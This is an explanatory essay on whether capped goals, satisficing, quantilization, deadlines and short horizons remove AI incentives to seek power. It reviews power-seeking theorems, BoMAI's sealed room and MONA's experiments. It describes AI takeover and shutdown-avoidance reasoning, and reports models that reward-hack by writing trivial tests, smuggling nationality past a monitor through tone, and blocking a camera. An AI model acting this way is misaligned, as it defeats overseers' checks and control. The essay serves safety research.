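A cap fixes the failure that Kwa and colleagues proved, but only if it applies to each answer's reward before averaging. If no reward can exceed 10, making some strange answer happen once in 100,000 times adds at most 0.0001 to the average, so a model can't raise its average reward much through a tiny change in its behaviour. If developers instead cap the average reward and keep the KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues find that nearly all the best policies do about as well as the reference model at what developers actually want. A few absurdly high rewards can bring the average up to the cap, and the penalty then favours leaving everything else unchanged. A capped-utility maximizer and an expected-utility satisficer differ in the same way.

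Caps can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which large gains and losses matter. If its developers clip its rewards to a narrow range, the agent has no reason to avoid bankruptcy more than a bad day's losses.

Whether a cap helps with over-optimization in general depends on where it is set. In the example with good and bad answers, suppose developers cap the reward at 2 and the program picks at random among the answers that tie for the highest reward. With a large sample, the chosen answer is good 89% of the time, and a larger sample doesn't lower that figure. With a cap at 100, a large enough sample lowers it to 51%. The 89% also depends on the random choice, because the cap doesn't determine which of the tied answers the program picks. A program that broke ties in favour of the longest or strangest answer might do much worse.

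Making the reward bounded may have no effect. If developers replace each positive reward r with r/(1 + r), every reward is below 1, but the answers keep their order and best-of-n picks the same one. Khalaf and colleagues convert rewards to ranks between 0 and 1, and their theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded too, but the true reward can still rise and then fall. Hsu and colleagues analyse rewards between 0 and 1 and still find cases in which best-of-n needs restraint. The student's exam score was also bounded, with a maximum of 20 points.

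People do confuse the two remedies. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* asked whether the idea amounted to pass/fail grading or a maximum on rewards. In the commenter's example, a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores. If the school used a pass mark instead of a sliding scale, good teachers who care about real learning could stop teaching to the test because they would pass anyway, while bad teachers would still do it in order to pass. This may be a good policy, but it is a cap, and it works by changing what the teachers stand to gain. Someone replied that quantilizing is a way for the school to hire a teacher, by picking at random from those above some level of performance. This works if there is a limited amount of faked performance among the candidates, but it offers no such assurance if every teacher is already gaming the tests as hard as possible.

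## Does settling for a good-enough plan remove the incentive to gain power?

People often say an AI has an incentive to gain power because it maximizes. More money, computers and operating time nearly always allow a slightly better plan, so an agent that insists on the best plan has a use for all of them. An agent that accepts a good-enough plan doesn't need that improvement, so it seems to have much less reason to seek power.

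Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the tendency to seek power depends on how easily one can point a decision procedure at different outcomes by changing its utility function, rather than on whether the procedure maximizes. Turner and other colleagues had proved a year earlier that, in certain simple environments, most goals give a maximizer a reason to stay alive and keep its options open. The newer argument also covers agents that don't maximize. Many outcomes are out of reach without power, so if a procedure can aim at anything, most of its possible targets require power. This holds whether the agent wants the best target or settles for an acceptable one.

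### Pac-Man and the ghost

In their example from the maze game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he survives and can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. Survival counts as power here because it keeps more outcomes available. They assume nothing about which outcome the agent prefers, so it may prefer being killed by the ghost.

Suppose the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. A maximizer goes left. If we swap the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's, it goes right. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli call the set of all six variants the orbit of the utility function. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each variant.

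| Value of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% | 33% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% | 33% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 67% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 67% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

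The minimizer picks the worst outcome. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of that outcome's utility, so it usually, but not always, picks the best one. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. The quantilizer, which the paper covers but doesn't tabulate, draws from the best half of a uniform base distribution over the three outcomes.

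The maximizer favours survival in four variants and the ghost in two. The satisficer favours survival in two variants and is equally likely to go either way in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the variants favour survival under every procedure they tabulate, but their figures for the satisficer show one third.

Every column averages two thirds. All five procedures depend only on the values of the outcomes, so over the whole orbit each outcome is chosen a third of the time, and two of the three require survival. Settling for an acceptable outcome changes which variants lead to power, but not the average.

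The satisficer in this example picks an outcome at random and then steers towards it. An agent that instead moved at random would probably run into the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two agents to someone driving to a random destination and someone turning the steering wheel at random.

### The theorem

Let A be the set of outcomes the agent can reach without power, and B the set it can reach only with power. A variant of the utility function favours B if it makes the agent more likely to choose from B than from A. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed way of swapping utilities turns every variant that favours A into one that favours B. It is retargetable n times over if n such swaps exist and they never produce the same variant twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit

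number of variants favouring B ≥ n × number of variants favouring A

The proof works by counting variants. The n swaps turn each variant that favours A into n variants that favour B. All the resulting variants are different, so at least n times as many variants favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Ties count for neither side, so two of the satisficer's variants favour B and none favour A, which meets the condition.

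Here n is the number of copies of A inside B. B contains n copies if relabelling the outcomes can turn A into n separate parts of B without changing the agent's menu as a whole. If one outcome is available without power and a thousand are available with it, n is 1,000. When B contains such copies, the theorem covers all five procedures in the table, as long as the quantilizer's base distribution is uniform. It also covers an agent that draws several options at random and takes the best. More generally, it covers any procedure that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including one that selects for a particular expected utility instead of a high one.

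The paper's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions over final screens favour leaving. But a learning algorithm has to find the exit first. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room, whatever the reward. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and is therefore much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this holds generally, and that algorithms are impressive partly because people can direct them at many tasks. If so, an agent that avoids power out of incompetence will stop avoiding it as it improves.

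### Why imitation can escape

The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that favours the outcomes available without power regardless of its utility function. An agent that always goes left is one example, since it does so under all six variants. Ignoring the utility function isn't enough, because an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also ignores it but survives two thirds of the time. An accurate imitator does what its demonstrators would do, whatever utilities someone assigns to the outcomes, so if they seldom grab power, it seldom does either. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, on other grounds, that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Most of the counterarguments they answer involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

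A quantilizer with a trusted base distribution also avoids the tendency to favour power, at least partly. Suppose the base distribution models a human manager who would take a power-gaining action 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 10% then takes one at most 10% of the time under every utility function, so changing the utility function can't make it favour power. A uniform base distribution, which nobody would choose for safety, lacks this protection.

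The protection may shrink when people rerun the imitator to get better results. Suppose 98% of the manager's actions achieve nothing remarkable, 1% achieve something remarkable without gaining power, and 1% achieve something remarkable by gaining power. If people rerun an imitator of the manager until it does something remarkable, they will get an action that gains power half the time.

A satisficer can also escape if, like Simon's, it considers its options in a fixed order and takes the first acceptable one. Suppose Pac-Man always considers the ghost first and still accepts anything worth at least 3. He then goes left in four of the six variants, and his average chance of survival falls from two thirds to one third. But if he accepts only the outcome worth 10, the order makes no difference, and he again survives in four variants.

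### Does a capped goal escape the count?

The same three outcomes can illustrate the effect of capped goals, which Turner and Tadepalli do not work through separately. Let utility be 1 if an outcome satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Swapping utilities between outcomes always gives another function with values 0 and 1, so a cap alone doesn't take an agent outside the theorem.

If only one outcome satisfies the goal, the orbit has three variants, one each for the cherry, the apple and the ghost. The two in which a fruit satisfies the goal require power. If two outcomes satisfy the goal, there are again three variants, but only the one in which both fruits satisfy it requires power. In the other two, the ghost and one of the fruits satisfy it, so a maximizer is indifferent between going left and going right.

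With more outcomes the effect can be much larger. Suppose there are 100 outcomes and the agent can reach 10 of them without power. If k outcomes satisfy the goal, the agent needs power only when all k lie among the other 90. This happens in a fraction C(90, k)/C(100, k) of the variants, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Outcomes that satisfy the goal | Variants that require power |
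|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.06% |

Easily met goals therefore greatly weaken the incentive to gain power, but only if the agent doesn't seek power when it is indifferent. In every row of the table, an agent that picks at random among all the outcomes that meet its goal still ends up with power 90% of the time on average.

A small difference in the chance of success can also end a maximizer's indifference to power. In the example with three outcomes, two of which satisfy the goal, suppose the agent's plans succeed 99% of the time without power and 99.9% of the time with it. By the certainty argument, a maximizer wants power in all three variants. A satisficer that accepts a 95% chance of success remains indifferent in two of them. If trying to gain power lowers the chance of success to 90%, the maximizer doesn't seek it in those two variants. The cap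 reduces how often an agent needs power to reach its goal, but what the agent does when it doesn't need power depends on the search rule and the risks.

### Is a count of goals a probability?

Even if most variants of a utility function favour power, developers may be unlikely to build an agent with one of those variants. Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to the earlier theorem about maximizers in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and thinks much of it also applies to later theorems. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a variant that favours robbing her, so half of the variants favour a crime. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises that share to three quarters. Yet Thorstad is no more likely to commit a crime, because nothing in his upbringing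 made the variants equally likely.

He argues that an AI trained on reasonably good data, even with many flaws, would be in a similar position. This is a plausible criticism of the count, but his evidence about AI systems is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. The refusal shows that GPT-4o identified the plan as monstrous, but it is weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do if nobody asked it about the plan.

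Turner has also come to reject some arguments of this type. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* begins by criticizing counting arguments about deceptive AI. In it, Turner also regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems under the influence of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote to the 2022 paper that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. The theorem still holds, but applying it to trained agents requires showing that different rewards would give them different goals, a step Turner and Tadepalli called speculation.

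Leaving out goals that training would rule out can improve the count. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) counts only the variants inside an allowed set of reward functions. The result then depends on the set. If it contains all six Pac-Man variants, nothing changes, and if it contains only the two that value the ghost most, a maximizer always goes left. Learning what belongs in the set requires studying training empirically, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

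Thorstad's Dreamland example raises a different difficulty. In the earlier theorem, shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave, which is why most reward functions favour avoiding it. Suppose designers replace that state with a network of harmless states, also inescapable, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If this sounds absurd because a sensible agent would see counting sheep as little different from being off, then the number of states was already a poor guide to what agents would favour in the original theorem.

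A defender could reply that factories and computers let an agent do things it might care about, while counting sheep doesn't. This is a good reply, but it relies on a view about what agents are likely to care about, so the conclusion no longer follows from the count alone.

These objections apply equally to a maximizer and to a satisficer that chooses at random, so they don't show that settling for a good-enough plan removes the incentive to gain power. If good training makes harmful goals unlikely, the agent is safer because of its goals, whichever rule it uses.

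### Valuing power and pursuing it

In his thesis of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that some things, such as resources and self-preservation, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes the inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Whether to pursue something depends on how useful it would be to have, what it would take to get, the risks and the alternatives.

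Gallow therefore asks what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were random. He gives each possible world a random value, independent of the others and with the same average. Worlds in this model include the agent's own choices, so an agent can dislike the act of taking power even if it would like the results. In a single decision between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

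In more complicated decisions, the agent somewhat favours options that leave less to chance, and in many cases it favours keeping its present desires. It also tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose it sees ten prizes one after another and can take only one. All else being equal, it takes the first prize only if it values that prize above the other nine, so it waits nine times out of ten, by the same arithmetic as in the Pac-Man example.

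Gallow denies that a bias towards options that lead to more choices is a bias towards power or survival. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is biased towards playing it. Getting rid of people might also leave an agent with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it.

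The bias against chance can even reverse the Pac-Man result. Suppose survival offers two gambles instead of two certain prizes: a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. Let the cherry, apple and ghost be worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order. If the ghost is worth 8, the better gamble is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, so a maximizer goes left. It also goes left if the ghost is worth 10, so it goes left in four of the six ways to assign these values. The right still has two options and the left has one, but the gambles aren't copies of a certain outcome, so the symmetry required by the theorem is missing. Power in the real world often comes with similar uncertainty.

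Gallow's assumption of independence is also open to question, because an agent that values one world highly will probably value very similar worlds highly. He has answered critics of his distribution by saying that he chose the most natural one he could find and meant it charitably, and by asking which one they would use instead. That is a fair reply to people who claim that random goals lead to power. But his results, like the ones he criticizes, still depend on a choice of distribution that nobody knows how to make well.

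*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on a distribution over goals. It argues from assumptions about an agent's persistence that humans' ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. But it concedes Gallow's main point, that we can't predict what the agent will do if we know the direction of an incentive but not its size.

Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe requires agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just agents that pursue power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. In the theorems, power just means being well placed to achieve a range of goals, which could include saving whales. An agent that avoids shutdown so it can save whales is a problem for its operators, but it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

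### When power is worth the trouble

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about goals and environments. He considers maximizers with random utility functions, and assumes only that the probabilities treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and exclude complete indifference. If one position lets an agent bring about everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

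Real choices seldom look like this, because gaining some abilities usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one such agents are likelier to choose. The proof compares agents that are easy and hard to please, and so bears directly on limited objectives. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can do one of two things:

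- **Block one outcome.** The other nine then have a probability of 1/9 each.
- **Promote one outcome.** It then has a probability of 3/12, and the other nine have 1/12 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of blocking | Expected utility of promoting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.917 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.111 | 0.25 |

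An agent that dislikes only one outcome is easy to please and wants the power to prevent that outcome, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. We can't say which option gives an agent more useful power unless we know which kind of goal it has. A modest goal can therefore change the kind of power an agent seeks, and an agent whose goal is almost fully met may still have a bad outcome to prevent.

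The disagreement over rankings matters less if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Every maximizer would assign that power close to its maximum utility. Tarsney expects most of them to find it tempting unless seeking it has serious downsides or they already expect to do very well without it. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, he thinks convergence may predict rather little. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense.

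An agent with an easily met goal fits the exception for agents that already expect to do well, since a ceiling on utility leaves it little to gain. Tarsney's results don't cover satisficers. A satisficer whose present position meets its threshold would accept either staying in that position or gaining absolute power.

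## Does a deadline or a short horizon make an agent safe?

Power takes time to gain and is useful only afterwards, which is why the workshop agent with a Friday deadline had no use for factories. But people use "time limit" to mean at least four different things, which give different kinds of protection, so a time limit is not as simple a safeguard as it looks.

### Four kinds of time limit

A deadline can be part of the goal, as in the workshop example, where the paperclips are due by Friday. The date is fixed, so it gets closer as the agent works.

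The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* defines a planning horizon as how far an agent looks into the future when it decides what to do. For example, a doctor who has time for a test before treating a patient plans in two stages. The horizon often moves forward as time passes, so the agent never reaches it.

A discounting agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. More distant rewards therefore count for less, but their weight never reaches zero.

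Finally, developers can train a system on short episodes, such as single conversations, and reward it only for what happens within each one. The trained system may still have a goal that extends beyond the episode.

An agent's planning horizon can also be short only because its search is limited. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead still aims to win the game. It stops at ten because its computer is slow, and it would search further on a faster one. An agent with a limited horizon in the strict sense leaves later events out of its score even when it can foresee them.

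### Twelve steps or thirteen

Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit a step by working. Alternatively, it can spend 10 steps gathering resources, earning nothing, and then earn 5 units a step. It has no cap on its utility and always picks the plan with the highest total. Over H steps, working earns H and gathering first earns 5(H − 10), so it gathers if

5(H − 10) > H, or H > 12.5

| Horizon (steps) | Work | Gather first | Choice |
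|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Work |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | Work |
| 13 | 13 | 15 | Gather |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | Gather |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,950 | Gather |

If the agent has no final step but discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step, working is worth 1/(1 − γ) and gathering is worth 5γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). It gathers if 5γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.85.

The agents with horizons of 12 and 13 steps are equally greedy and search equally hard, but only the 13-step agent gathers resources, because of its extra step.

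Discounting gives weaker protection than a cut-off when the goal has no cap. Suppose the resources would bring in a million units a step instead of five. With a horizon of 10 steps, the agent still earns nothing by gathering, so it keeps working. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would have ignored the five units, but it values the million at 1,000,000 × 0.5¹⁰, about 977 times as much as working. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed discount unless the designers also cap what the agent can earn in a step.

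A cut-off fails in a different way, when the agent gets faster. If the agent learns to gather the resources in two steps instead of ten, it will gather them whenever its horizon is longer than 2.5 steps. A 10-step horizon no longer prevents this once gathering takes fewer than 8 steps. Designers therefore have to compare the horizon with the time a capable agent would need to gain power, and that time is likely to shrink.

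### Milk as soon as possible

Gallow uses an errand to show that some goals give even a superintelligent agent no reason to seek power. The agent's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

That is right about most of what the agent might do on the way to the store, though it might still steal a fast car. But by the certainty argument, the agent can't be sure after the delivery that it brought milk. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the bottle contains cream. Discovering the mistake an hour sooner would then save an expected 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 minutes of waiting. The gain is tiny, but the agent has nothing else to do and the goal has no deadline, so it has a reason to keep checking and to build better equipment for checking.

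Suppose the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes. Once the time is up, the agent has succeeded or failed, and further checks can't change the result. All its plans then have the same score, so it has no reason to build anything.

The ten-minute goal limits the quantity of milk as well as the time, and it needs both limits. An agent that wanted as much milk as possible within ten minutes would have a reason to empty the store.

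The agent also has to be sure that the deadline has passed. If the goal refers to ten minutes of real time, a maximizer might suspect that its clock runs fast, and even a tiny chance that time remains would give it a reason to continue. Designers can avoid this by having the program count its own steps and give no score for anything after the last one. They can also switch the agent off at the deadline, when it has almost no reason to resist.

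### A quota for every year

A modest goal that renews itself might seem just as safe as a single order. Suppose an agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the planet's resources for more checks could go wrong in either case, and here that would threaten next year's quota. After thousands of recounts, this risk is larger than the chance of a miscount, so the agent should stop counting.

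The counting seems correct, but the future years that make the agent cautious also give it something to protect. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the owners close the workshop for good, and each year in which the agent meets its quota is worth 1. The agent could seize the workshop. If it succeeds, nobody can ever close it, and if it fails, production ends at once.

| Years that count | Expected value of leaving things alone | Value of a successful seizure | Chance of success needed |
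|---|---|---|---|
| This year only | 0.98 | 1 | 98% |
| The next 100 years | 42.5 | 100 | 42.5% |
| All future years | 49 | Unlimited | Any |

The agent with a century of quotas would attempt a takeover with even odds of success to keep the workshop open, though it wouldn't risk one to recount its paperclips. Its goal for each year is as modest as that of the agent with a single quota, so the danger comes from the longer horizon.

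The yearly goal would be much safer if the agent cared each January only about the year ahead. It would then be in the top row of the table every year.

### Harm on Saturday

An agent with a Friday deadline has no incentive to cause or prevent harm on Saturday. Suppose the workshop agent can make 125 paperclips by Friday if it runs its machine without stopping to oil it, but this will set the building on fire on Saturday. That plan scores 125 and hiring the mechanic scores 118.8, so the agent lets the building burn. A human employee with the same deadline would usually have a reason to prevent the fire, because they would still have to work there on Monday.

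The same goes for anything the agent leaves running. The fastest way to make a few more paperclips by Friday may be to write a program that orders wire and builds machines without limit. The agent has no reason to give this program a deadline or to spend Friday afternoon switching it off.

Some harmful shortcuts are also quick. A theft or break-in can take minutes, and language models already cheat within single tasks. A deadline rules out slow routes to power, so it protects people best when all the dangerous routes are slow.

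### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that cares only about the current episode and can't affect the outside world until that episode ends.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) designed the agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* to solve a problem with reinforcement learning. A sufficiently capable agent could get more reward by taking control of the rewards and removing anyone who might interfere. They argue that AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised earlier, would do this if it could. Capping the reward at each step doesn't prevent it, because the agent can still gain by securing the maximum at every step for the rest of its life.

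BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps give zero reward. By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, all the rewards it is maximizing are fixed, so taking over the world would not increase them, even if the agent had a plan that would work.

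The agent weighs many hypotheses about how the world works and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes it lets a human mentor choose the actions, with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

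The proof about asking for help starts with the information the agent expects to gain in an episode, which is at least the probability that it asks multiplied by what it would learn by asking. That probability is itself proportional to what it would learn, so the expected gain is at least proportional to the probability squared. The agent has only a finite amount to learn, so the squared probabilities must add up to a finite total over all episodes.

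Both results assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. One way to guarantee this is to include every computable hypothesis, but then nobody could run the agent.

### What the agent has to believe

The sealed room makes BoMAI safe only if the agent also believes that outside events can't affect its rewards. After the door opens, the rewards still exist as numbers in the computer's memory, and the agent might suspect that these numbers are what count. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this hypothesis and the truth equally well. An agent that believed the hypothesis would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the numbers.

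To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues penalize hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Predicting what happens between episodes carries no penalty. The dangerous hypotheses assume that outside events affect the current rewards, so predicting those rewards requires keeping track of the outside world too, which should take more memory. A hypothesis that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a probability proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, ten extra units make a hypothesis ten billion times less likely at the start, other things being equal.

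Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the agent becomes almost certain to eventually plan with only harmless hypotheses. The theorem assumes that every dangerous hypothesis that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the truth. As evidence, they cite a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This pattern fits the assumption but is far from testing it, since none of those programs had to infer whether its rewards came from an operator or a memory cell.

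The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, since the mentor could demonstrate the effect of opening the door in a few episodes, but they offer it only as an intuition.

### What leaves the room with the operator

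Even a perfectly short-sighted BoMAI has a reason to convince the operator that its answers are right, whether or not they are. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistakes and try again. For example, a team could go into the room and ask for the best argument that the agent's last proposal will fail.

They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. They reply that the agent can act on the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

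That works for a threat that the operator recognizes. But the operator might leave with an impressive design for a drug that turns out to be poisonous, or a program with a flaw that nobody notices. The agent can produce either without wanting the damage, since it only needs its work to look good until the door opens. Trying again can correct a faulty proof, but a faulty drug may harm people before anyone can try again.

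In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that people could build this kind of agent, but that it would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact rapidly with the economy.

### Shortening the horizon in training

A sealed room doesn't suit an agent that has to write software or use the web. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead shortens the horizon during training to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

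Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it in the episode, so it also strengthens actions that set up later cheating. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) strengthens each action according to its own reward only, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero or a horizon of one step.

An agent trained in this way might never learn to prepare for anything, so an overseer adds a reward for how useful each action seems for the rest of the task. Training then favours the action with the highest value of

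immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it leads to. An agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer understands the purpose of each step, but it gains nothing from preparations that only make sense as part of a trick. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later rewards. It still has an incentive to win immediate approval, for instance by making an action look better than it is.

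### Three ways to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks designed to make cheating possible. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. MONA led to lower rewards but better programs. The model tried this approach under both kinds of training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

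In another task, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality.

The model with ordinary training almost never set off the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without access to the nationality. It had learned to pass the information on through its tone, for example by describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model did much worse, while the model trained with MONA did about as well as before.

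The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model got more reward for mentioning nationality, and it still passed the information on through its tone.

In the remaining task, an agent on a grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could push in both boxes if it first used one to block the camera, and the reward for the second box offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agents needed a longer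 horizon to do the intended task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons let the agents do the task well but were too short for them to learn to block the camera.

### When the approval looks ahead

The overseer's approval can undo the benefit of the short horizon if it depends on later results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the reward from a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The model that rewrote the application again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the reward for that step now depended on what happened later.

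MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in it. Keeping steps that small becomes harder as agents become more capable.

Short-sighted training may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in January 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes did limited harm. The experiments support their claim that MONA can stop tricks that an overseer doesn't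 notice. They are weaker evidence of how much MONA reduces performance on long tasks, since both tasks with language models had only two steps.

### Should the law limit horizons?

If long horizons are what make capable agents dangerous, governments could restrict agents that have them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, and making reporting mandatory.

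Their argument starts from the same problem as BoMAI, the incentive to get rid of people who might withhold reward. Safety tests probably wouldn't reveal this incentive. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers might have to give a system the opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. They could use a fake opportunity, but Cohen said in the interview that this would work only until an agent recognized the test. Years of good results with less capable agents would then be irrelevant.

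In the interview, the host quoted the article's definition of a long-term planning agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition includes neither a cap on the goal nor a search that stops at a good-enough plan. It would cover an agent that wanted a single paperclip to exist in a hundred years, but not an agent that planned only as far as Friday, even if it would rob every wire mill in town by then. The definition also doesn't specify how long a horizon must be to count as long. In the gathering example, the critical length fell from 12.5 steps to 2.5 when the agent got faster.

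Cohen accepts that the definition includes some harmless agents, and even some that would be "magnificent". He thinks a ban should cover them anyway until researchers can tell which ones are safe. He suggests deciding which agents are capable enough to ban by listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing power needed to produce them. He calls computing power a crude measure, and mentions thresholds from 10 to the power of twenty-something to 10 to the power of thirty-something operations. He would exempt systems that only imitate people.

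*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences would be easier to observe than an agent's goals, but they don't show how far into the future those goals extend. An agent might work alone on a task for a month and care about nothing that happens afterwards, while another might need only one action to serve a goal decades away.

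### Goals that outlast an episode

A ban on agents designed for long-term goals would not obviously cover agents that acquire such goals by accident. BoMAI's horizon is written into its program, but a neural network trained on short episodes has no code limiting its goals to a single episode. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether such a network might develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

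He thinks so mainly because goals don't usually come with time limits. If a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem in each episode, it may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal needn't expire after five minutes. Similarly, a model trained to collect gold coins might learn the goal of getting coins in general rather than coins in this episode. If it doesn't know that there are other episodes, both goals lead to the same behaviour.

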